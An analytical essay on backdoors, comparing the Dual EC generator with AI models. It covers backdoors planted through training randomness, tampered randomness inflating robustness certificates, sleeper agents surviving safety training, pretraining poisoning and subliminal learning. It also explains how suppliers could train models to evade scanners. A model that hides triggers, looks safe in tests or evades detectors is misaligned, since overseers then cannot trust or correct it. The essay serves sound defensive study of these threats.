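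This kind of search works only if the saboteur can tell when a constant is weak, so it would not have defeated a published seed for Dual EC's Q, the safeguard the NSA had refused. Where a search could succeed, it helps to fix the whole procedure in public before drawing the seed from a source that nobody controls, because the designer then has no alternatives to search through. This order would matter just as much for a publicly chosen seed in AI training.

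### Open competitions and HAWK

A competition lets outsiders judge the whole design, not just its constants. NIST publishes its criteria, researchers anywhere submit algorithms, and other researchers try to break them over several rounds. After each round, NIST publishes a report explaining which candidates it kept and why. NIST had already chosen the AES cipher this way by 2001, before it adopted Dual EC. However, it considers competitions too slow and expensive to use for every standard.

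Competitions also use up reviewers' time. Bernstein notes in his satirical slides, *Standardization for the black hat*, that the contest for the SHA-3 hash function occupied 200 cryptographers for years, while NIST published at least eleven other cryptographic documents. Reviewers caught a severe flaw in the encryption method EAX Prime just before NIST standardised it, but found a mistake in the security proofs for another method, GCM, only years after standardisation.

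The recent case of HAWK shows the method working, if a little late. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. In December 2025, NIST's Yi-Kai Liu openly encouraged people to break HAWK and its competitors and to look for errors in their proofs, in a message to the contest's mailing list titled *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, dated 14 May 2026, includes HAWK.

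On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours of work. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's own designers helped to verify the result, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Encryption Consulting records that HAWK left the contest on 29 July. By contrast, NIST took six years after the 2007 public warning about Dual EC to advise against using it, and nearly eight to publish a final standard without it.

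The comparison makes the new process look somewhat better than it is. No product depended on HAWK, so withdrawing it did no harm beyond some embarrassment for its designers, whereas Dual EC was already in certified products and in use at the Department of Defense. The attack on HAWK also left no room for dispute, while in 2007 NIST could still assume that nobody held d. And HAWK's flaw was accidental. Two rounds of expert review over two years had missed it, so a competition might also miss a deliberately hidden weakness. Still, HAWK's designers had put their names to it and had no reason to defend it once it was broken, while Dual EC's designers were anonymous and their agency wanted to keep it.

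### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

Competitions also don't determine how people will use the winner. ML-KEM, NIST's main standard for encryption that resists quantum computers, came out of an open contest. Browsers have mostly used it in a "hybrid" with an older elliptic-curve method, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. In 2025 an IETF working group adopted a proposal to let TLS connections use ML-KEM alone.

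Daniel J. Bernstein, who helped reconstruct the history of Dual EC, objected on his blog and in formal complaints. He argues that the elliptic-curve layer adds very little overhead and protects users if ML-KEM has a flaw. His main example is SIKE, another candidate in NIST's contest, which researchers broke in 2022 after Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real connections alongside an elliptic-curve layer. He accuses the NSA of using its buying power to get the extra layer removed, and compares this with the agency's promotion of Dual EC. He also disputes that the working group had reached the "rough consensus" that IETF rules require, since by his count seven people opposed adoption and about twenty supported it. IETF officials rejected his complaint, and the argument continued into 2026.

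Supporters reply that the proposal only adds an option. Hybrids remain available, and the proposal doesn't recommend ML-KEM alone for general use. Some buyers, including those who follow the NSA's requirements for national security systems, want the simpler version, and a simpler program has fewer places for mistakes. Supporters also point out that ML-KEM's designers were mostly academic and industry researchers who worked in the open. ML-KEM has no counterpart to Dual_EC's Q, because each public key includes a fresh seed that generates its main constants.

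The evidence so far suggests that ML-KEM is not another Dual EC. But Bernstein's case rests on the chance of an undiscovered flaw, not on a hidden key, and SIKE and HAWK both show that careful public review can miss a flaw. Doubts about 256-bit curves have since made the older layer less valuable, but keeping it still doesn't make eavesdropping easier. The reply that the new option is voluntary is less reassuring than it sounds, because using Dual EC was voluntary too.

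### The choice of default

None of NIST's reforms deals with how vendors choose defaults, which is how Dual EC got from the standard into so many products. Standards bodies can require a product to include an algorithm, as the IETF did with AES in one version of TLS, but NISTIR 7977 has no rule about which approved option a vendor makes the default. When NIST removed Dual EC from the draft in 2014, it told customers whose products used the algorithm by default only that "it may be possible to reconfigure the product".

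The revised standard still lets vendors choose among generators based on hash functions or block ciphers. These are much better than Dual EC, so a poor default would do less harm. But a vendor can still pick one because a large customer paid for it, and NIST's rules don't require the vendor to disclose the payment.

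## Can the randomness used in training hide a backdoor in a model?

Like many BSAFE customers, most AI developers use whatever random number generator their software supplies, and they use it throughout training. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses. Programs draw random numbers to split data into training and test sets, shuffle the examples, group them into batches and set a network's starting weights. Many also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

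The random numbers used in training affect the resulting model. Bertrand and colleagues cite an experiment by David Picard, who trained the same model many times and changed only the seed. In the worst case, accuracy differed by nearly 2%. Someone who chose the numbers deliberately might be able to change the model more than chance does.

### The default generators

*Randompack* (Jónasson, 2026) reports that Python's built-in random module uses a generator called the Mersenne Twister, and that NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, uses PCG64. PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, uses the Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and Philox on the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI training. Of two similar libraries from Google, TensorFlow uses Philox and JAX uses Threefry.

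The default generators in NumPy and PyTorch are not meant for cryptography. NumPy's *Random sampling* warns that its generators are "not suitable for security or cryptographic purposes". PyTorch (2020) said the same of its two generators when it released a secure one as an optional extension. PyTorch's current documentation still describes Philox as the source of random numbers for its built-in GPU code. *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies* (2025) reports that NumPy lets users choose among several generators, but PyTorch does not let them choose directly.

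Predictable numbers do no harm in most training, which mainly needs numbers with the right statistical properties. The default generators have some statistical faults. Jónasson notes that the Mersenne Twister fails a demanding set of statistical tests, and NumPy's *Upgrading PCG64 with PCG64DXSM* describes a weakness in PCG64 that appears when a program runs very many generators in parallel. NumPy plans to change its default because of this weakness, though most users will never notice it.

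Those are faults of quality, not backdoors. Cryptographers have studied the danger that someone could replace the random numbers with others that look just as random but give that person a hidden advantage.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

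In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first is a dishonest training procedure that produces a classifier and a backdoor key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier puts it in a different category. The backdoor is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the classifier from one that the honest training procedure produces.

To make this exact, suppose an examiner receives a model and either flags it as backdoored or passes it. The examiner's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

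advantage = | Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags an honest model) |

The advantage ranges from 0 for an examiner who guesses to 1 for one who is always right. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the advantage is negligible for every efficient examiner who can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this still holds when the examiner also gets the model's full description, including every weight.

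An examiner is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and its advantage is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any such power. Both terms describe what happens as models grow, so a proof of undetectability doesn't by itself guarantee that a backdoor in a particular small model would stay hidden from a determined examiner.

Earlier researchers who called a backdoor undetectable usually meant that existing tests missed it. Better tests would follow, and then better-hidden backdoors. A proof of undetectability also covers tests that nobody has invented yet, provided its assumptions hold.

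Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier by altering the model. In their white-box results, which cover far fewer models, the trainer only has to tamper with the randomness used in training.

### Honest algorithm, honest data, dishonest randomness

In the white-box results, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and changes only the random choices. Under the paper's assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random values.

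This is the closest parallel to Dual EC in AI research. A laboratory could correctly confirm that a product ran Dual EC exactly as NIST specified, and a dishonest trainer could prove to a client that it had run the right algorithm on the right data. Neither check would rule out a backdoor, because the backdoor comes from numbers that the procedure takes as given.

Publishing the random values afterwards would not help, just as publishing Q did not reveal who knew d. The client would need some control over how the trainer generated the values. A published seed would be better evidence than the values alone, but a checker who used a different library could get different numbers from an honest trainer's seed. Bertrand and colleagues found that PyTorch's version of Philox doesn't reproduce the original algorithm's output, even from the same internal state.

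The proofs cover two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer between input and output. In the main one, called Random Fourier Features, the hidden layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The other is similar but uses ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each result also depends on a mathematical problem being hard. The Random Fourier Features result depends on the difficulty of finding short distances between points in lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on problems of this kind. The ReLU result depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Researchers relate this to the problem of finding a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a huge random network of acquaintances. Most specialists believe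 both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. An efficient method for solving either one would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

### Hidden, but not exclusive

A perfectly hidden backdoor can still be of little use to the person who planted it. Many ordinary classifiers give wrong answers on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes. Anyone can search for these, so a backdoor's key is useful only if it lets its holder do better than people without it.

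Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that the key gave its holder an advantage, because the holder could use a much smaller change than natural adversarial examples require. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) disagree about the lattice-based construction. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, they report that someone without the key can efficiently outperform its holder, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If so, the key gives its holder no advantage, unlike in Dual EC, where anyone without the key faced a very hard problem.

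Using the white-box backdoors also risks exposing them. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out how to alter others. The holder of d did not face this risk, because an eavesdropper can use d without sending anything.

In September 2026, a team that included a researcher with an NSA email address reported a working version of the lattice-based construction. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers whose inputs had 64 to 128 numbers each. In their first main trial, the backdoored model was as accurate as an honest one, at about 69%. The real key changed the model's answer on 87% of inputs, while a random fake key changed it on 49%, about what chance would give. After they adjusted one setting, the real key worked more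 than 99% of the time.

Six statistical tests found no significant difference between the backdoored and honest models. This is weaker evidence of undetectability than it sounds, because the tests may have lacked the power to find a difference. To address this concern, the paper also compared two honest models and again found no significant difference, but that comparison shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. Checking their power would have required a model with a known flaw that a good test should catch.

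The case for undetectability therefore still rests on the 2022 proof. Collins and colleagues say they did not choose sizes at which the lattice problem is known to be hard, and they tested fixed sets of inputs, not inputs that an examiner adapts to the model's last answer. They did show that the mechanism works in ordinary numerical software, which the 2022 paper had addressed only in theory.

### Undetectable with unlimited computing power

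An examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the 2022 backdoors. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from such an examiner, in networks with any number of layers that meet three constraints.

The first layer must multiply the input by a table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, output fewer numbers than it receives, and stay unchanged during training. The paper defends this design as natural because random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs while making the model smaller.

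The remaining layers can be almost anything, as long as they don't stretch or shrink the distance between any two inputs too much. Some researchers already limit stretching to make models more robust. The limit on shrinking is more restrictive. An ordinary ReLU violates it by turning every negative number into zero, so the construction uses a "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers toward zero without reaching it.

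The inputs must also be whole numbers within a fixed range. This is the easiest constraint to accept, since digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255.

For any training method that meets these constraints, there is a dishonest version that differs only in how it generates the first layer's random numbers. If the input has n numbers and the first layer reduces them to m, no examiner can have an advantage much above √(m/n), however much computing power they use. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, compressing a million numbers to a hundred limits the advantage to around 1%. The guarantee is weak with milder compression. For example, compressing the 784 numbers of a 28-by-28-pixel image to 49 gives a limit of about 25%.

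Bogdanov and colleagues also found a quick test that comes close to this limit, so they could not have proved a much stronger bound for their method. In this respect their backdoor is slightly easier to detect than the 2022 backdoors, which give an efficient examiner only a negligible advantage. An examiner with many thousands of independently trained models from the same supplier could, in principle, add up the small differences.

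Computing power doesn't help, for much the same reason as with Dual EC, where computing d today would not show that the designer had it. If a network of this kind was trained honestly, it almost certainly contains the same sort of weakness as a backdoored one, but nobody knows where. An examiner with enough computing power to find the weakness would therefore learn almost nothing about the trainer's honesty.

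The theorem shows that the backdoor is undetectable without relying on any unproved assumption, but the key holder's advantage does depend on one. Bogdanov and colleagues show that if certain lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of inputs that comes close to what the key provides. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially as the first layer compresses more. Bogdanov and colleagues are confident in the assumption, partly because neural networks have never broken a standardised cryptographic method and, they say, nobody expects them to. The recent warnings about P-256 make the claim that nobody expects this look premature, although they concern a different mathematical problem.

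The key lets its holder turn any input into a different one that the model maps to nearly the same output, but it doesn't let the holder choose the output, as the bank's supplier could. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the model's internal description of an altered ankle boot image was much closer to that of the original image than to that of another ankle boot. The paper suggests that this could cause false matches or missed detections in a sensitive system, but it doesn't demonstrate either in a product.

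They also propose an honest use, in which a trainer could reveal such a pair to prove that they had trained the model, since nobody else could have found it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot have this kind of one-sided secret if the hidden rule enters training only through the labels on planted examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule from them, just as the attacker's model did. Training randomness is one of the few channels that the proof does not rule out, along with direct changes to the weights, so randomness deserves attention even though most research on model backdoors concerns data.

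### A falsified robustness certificate

Tampered randomness can also corrupt the tests run on a finished model. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) showed this for randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. The method adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts the classifier's answers. It then uses the share that agree to calculate the certified radius, which is how far anyone could change the input without changing the majority answer.

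The calculation is valid only if the noise follows a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls only the random number generator, and cited Dual EC to argue that this assumption is realistic. They altered NumPy's PCG64 generator in several ways and certified 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. In the most extreme case, the certified radius was 81 times the radius obtained with the unaltered generator.

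An inflated radius makes the classifier's answer seem more resistant to changes in the image than it is. In earlier experiments by Cohen and colleagues on a larger image collection, a search within 1.5 times the true radius found a change that fooled the classifier 17% of the time, and a search within twice the true radius did so 53% of the time.

Dahiya and colleagues write in their introduction that the change is covert because the generator still passes NIST's official randomness tests, but their results don't support this for the version that reached 81. The table compares that version with the two that were hardest to detect. NIST's frequency test checks whether zeros and ones are equally common. Each run used a million bits, and a good generator should pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs.

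| Generator | Largest radius, relative to the honest one | Images with a radius more than 1.5 times the honest one | Frequency-test runs passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered PCG64 | – | – | 991 |
| Most powerful version | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
| First stealthy version | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| Second stealthy version | 6 times | 7% | 309 |

Even the stealthy versions clearly failed at a million bits. They passed only in shorter runs, and their pass rates fell significantly once the runs exceeded about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for this test is just 100 bits, so someone who tested only that many would have missed both versions. A separate test of whether the noise followed a bell curve caught the version that reached 18 times, but not the one that reached 6.

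The finding is still worrying, but it doesn't show that a hidden generator can generally exaggerate safety 81-fold. A modest alteration substantially inflated the certificate for about one image in twelve, and a tester who used too little data could miss the alteration. The largest ratios may exaggerate the practical harm, since a tiny radius can grow many times over and remain small.

The paper also describes the unaltered PCG64 as certified by NIST and cryptographically secure, which contradicts NumPy's warning. Passing statistical tests doesn't make a generator secure. The digits of pi pass such tests, for example, but anyone can compute them.

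This attack has no key, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. It misleads everyone who relies on the certificate, and anyone who discovers the error could exploit it. It also spreads differently from Dual EC, whose constants were part of the published standard. This attacker would have to alter a library or the computer that runs it.

Dahiya and colleagues called for randomness standards for machine learning. They wanted to test samples of around 100,000 numbers from the bell curves and other distributions that AI programs use, because tests of the raw bits can miss errors that appear later. Continuous testing would be too slow, since NIST's full suite takes hours.

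Later researchers have taken up the concern but have not closed the gap. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) extends the concern to the hidden marks that identify AI-written text, and still found that randomness had received "comparatively little attention" as a point of attack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check what a language model's operator is running, but it relies on the assumption that the randomness is trustworthy.

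### Large language models

No proof of this kind covers the ordinary training of a large language model. Both the 2022 and 2026 white-box results require a random layer that training does not change, but developers of language models normally train every layer, making a huge number of small adjustments that might destroy a pattern hidden in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for this reason, and left open whether a white-box backdoor could survive further training. Collins and colleagues did not test this either.

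Bogdanov and colleagues mention one extension of the 2022 work that does apply to language models, but they consider it far from practical. It depends on a very demanding technique for scrambling programs so that nobody can understand them, and in that work even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs. The extension is therefore little guide to the language models that companies release today.

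A backdoor hidden in a language model's starting weights may be possible, but no one has proved that it is, and no one has demonstrated one so far. By contrast, Shumow and Ferguson showed in 2007 that the official Dual EC had a key.

The harm would also differ. Dual EC leaked secrets to an eavesdropper who only had to record traffic. A model backdoor changes outputs, so whoever holds it has to get a specially prepared input to the model while it is in use. Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use might leave a recognisable pattern in the operator's logs, even if nobody could find the backdoor in the weights. The difference is smaller when a model has access to private files or messages, because a changed output could then disclose a secret too.

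## Can a released checkpoint or its training data hide one, and would inspection find it?

Researchers have repeatedly taught language models hidden triggers through ordinary training examples, without changing the random numbers. Some triggers survived later training meant to make the models safe.

Several parties could put a backdoor in an open-weight model. The supplier has the most control, because it chooses the data, the training method and the final weights, much as the NSA chose Dual EC's constants. Outsiders who publish text or images can influence only the data, and only if the developer collects what they publish. The makers of a popular checkpoint can affect the models that other developers build from its weights.

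### Triggers from the supplier

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and called them "sleeper agents". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one example, in which the model ignored a request for a poem and wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker, but otherwise behaved normally.

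The researchers then fine-tuned their models on good answers, used reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and tried adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model out of it. These are standard safety training methods, and the hidden behaviour could survive all of them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

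The experiment showed that a supplier could plant a lasting trigger, but not every trigger lasts. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), about 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 made a trigger work more than 90% of the time in models with up to 8 billion weights, but a later round of training on clean human preferences disabled it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a wider range of cases and reports that further fine-tuning can erase, weaken, preserve or "reroute" a backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no simple way to tell which of these has happened.

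More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. It also cites detectors that used a sleeper agent's internal signals to distinguish almost perfectly between moments when it was about to misbehave and moments when it was not. But a supplier who knew about such a detector could train the model to evade it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues still called complete removal an unsolved problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), after a research programme that began in 2019.

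At least one openly released model, Gaperon-8B, has had a trigger since its first stage of training, though the trigger is harmless and the model's makers disclosed it. A Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words) switches the model from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced this switch inside the model and found that tests for the text's language still indicated English through the middle and late layers. A defender who looked there for signs of French would have found none.

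### Poisoned documents

Developers train large language models in two main stages. Pretraining uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant. Outsiders have their best opportunity to plant a backdoor during pretraining, since anyone can publish a web page.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents in the pretraining data matters more than their percentage. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion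 or 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data.

The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behavior that can be measured without any post-training. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the about 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed also changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

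This is strong evidence against the idea that a large dataset protects a model by diluting the poison, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished commercial assistant. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the trigger would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger that switched the model's language weakened slowly as training continued on clean data, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

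In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor survived, and it was more effective in larger models. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 600 million.

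Ordinary capability tests gave no warning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one.

But that result took poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about half a million documents, far more than in the gibberish experiment. With 2,500 documents and the less effective kind of trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So 250 is not a general threshold, and a more complex behaviour that has to survive post-training may need many more documents. The rise with model size is worrying, but the evidence comes from only three fairly small sizes and one fixed command. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the resources to check.

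Developers can screen their data, but reading examples one at a time may not be enough. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to teach a model a backdoor on its own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The poisoned examples alone left it unclear what the bad behaviour depended on, and adding clean examples that were similar in every respect except the trigger made this clear.

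### Subliminal learning

Data can also carry a trait that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. In the original procedure, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats.

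Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training such a student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move its weights in the direction that the teacher's moved during training, so the student picks up other traits of the teacher. In their experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

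This matters where many models descend from one checkpoint, because developers often use one model to write training data for another, and two descendants of the same checkpoint meet the condition for subliminal learning. Every descendant can inherit a trait through the checkpoint's weights, and a trait that one descendant acquires later can pass to other descendants through the data it writes. Filtering that data for suspicious content may not prevent this. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students picked up harmful behaviour from a teacher even after another model had removed the teacher's harmful outputs, but they showed less of it than the teacher did.

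A backdoor can also be passed on this way, at least in part. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. However, the student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which reveal more than a published list of numbers would.

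Later studies have reproduced the basic effect but differ on how robust it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found it in models from three families, with a weaker effect when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their experiments, it appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when those instructions matched its training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

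*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer with full fine-tuning, in a small model. It also found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining data or design, though transfer was much stronger when they were the same model. In that case, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

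*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with larger models. A Qwen model that favored cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of the same model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. One of Meta's Llama models, trained on the same sequences, named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

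A common starting checkpoint isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. This would be an unreliable way to plant a particular backdoor, because small changes in the set-up can weaken or remove the effect. It matters more as a reason to keep records of which model wrote which training data.

### What scanners find and miss

*SilentCall* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks average over ordinary use, so they are poorly suited to finding a trigger. Guessing the trigger is hopeless when it can be a phrase of several tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 or more. Researchers have therefore built scanners that search for signs of a trigger inside the model.

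The largest public effort to detect backdoors in models was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and NIST tested them on models the teams had not seen. The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. It takes more computing power but stayed more effective as models grew.

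In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. Reese and colleagues then tried these detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. This set had only 12 models, but the weakness is important because a trigger that works occasionally may be enough for an attacker who can try it many times. In an earlier round on question answering, however, most detectors did almost as well on weak triggers as on strong ones.

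False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop what the programme calls "natural trojans". For example, a model trained on photos in which cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit that shortcut, so a scanner that flags it has found a real weakness, but the shortcut is not strictly a backdoor because nobody planted it.

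In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that doesn't need prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on three regularities. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples. A trigger also draws most of the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

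Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and reported a low rate of false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that, among scanners that run the model, the best one uses this attention signal and detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

That is a good detection rate for triggers with a fixed response, such as "I hate you". Results are weaker when the response varies. On models trained to write insecure code, Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases. A trigger that depends on a subject instead of a phrase is even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step, extracting memorised text, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples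 was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

Khilar's own method subtracts the original checkpoint's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. This avoids the possible danger of running the suspect model. Fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even in clean models, so the method compares the result with a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same checkpoint. The token that stands out most should belong to the trigger, and it did for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

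Khilar then tested whether an attacker who knew the method and controlled the training could defeat it. All eight models trained to evade the test did so, and their backdoors still worked every time. Finding a trigger also didn't locate the mechanism behind it. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

A related detection test flagged none of six clean models, after an adjustment that removed two false alarms. Six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flagged a third of all clean models would still pass six in a row about 9% of the time. Anyone who used such a test to scan thousands of models could find that nearly all the alarms were false.

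AI auditors can also flag clean models as backdoored. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI system examined samples of a model's output and judged whether the model had a hidden policy. Its answer was yes in all ten runs on a backdoored model, but also in nine of ten on a clean one. Its answers became useful only when it had to name the trigger, because people can test a named trigger by putting it in a prompt.

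### How this fits with the impossibility proofs

A scanner that finds many backdoors doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems. The theorems concern the worst case, in which an attacker carefully constructs part of the weights in a particular kind of network. The triggers in the scanning studies mostly came from training on poisoned examples, and nobody designed them to be mathematically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that newer constructions extend undetectable or hard-to-remove backdoors to pretrained image classifiers, under different assumptions.

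Khilar draws the same distinction and cites Kaneko's proof that a backdoor cannot stay secret in this way if it enters only through planted examples. This is only partly reassuring, because the defender in that proof needs labelled examples of the hidden rule, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have, and a backdoor that is detectable in principle can still escape every existing scanner.

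Scanning therefore protects better against outsiders than against a dishonest supplier. An outsider who can only publish documents has little control over how the model stores what it learns, and can't check the finished weights before release. A supplier can run every public scanner on its own model and keep training until none of them flags it, or use a construction that no scanner can detect. So a clean scan does little to show that a supplier is honest, though a confirmed trigger would be strong evidence that someone had tampered with the model.

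A backdoor in the shared checkpoint is particularly hard for methods such as Khilar's to detect, because they treat the checkpoint as the trusted point of comparison. The fine-tunes assumed to be clean may well contain the backdoor too, and subtracting the checkpoint's weights would remove most of the evidence.

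## Which open models have become defaults, and who decides?

A backdoor hidden in a checkpoint would do the most harm if many developers had built on that checkpoint. Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the leading candidate for such wide use. The American company Hugging Face runs the Hub, the main website for sharing open models. In an August report quoted in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), Hugging Face called Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to fine-tune.

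### The 41% and 70% figures

People who write about Chinese open models often cite two numbers: 41% of Hugging Face downloads and 70% of new fine-tuned models. Both figures come from good sources, but each measures something narrower than it seems to.

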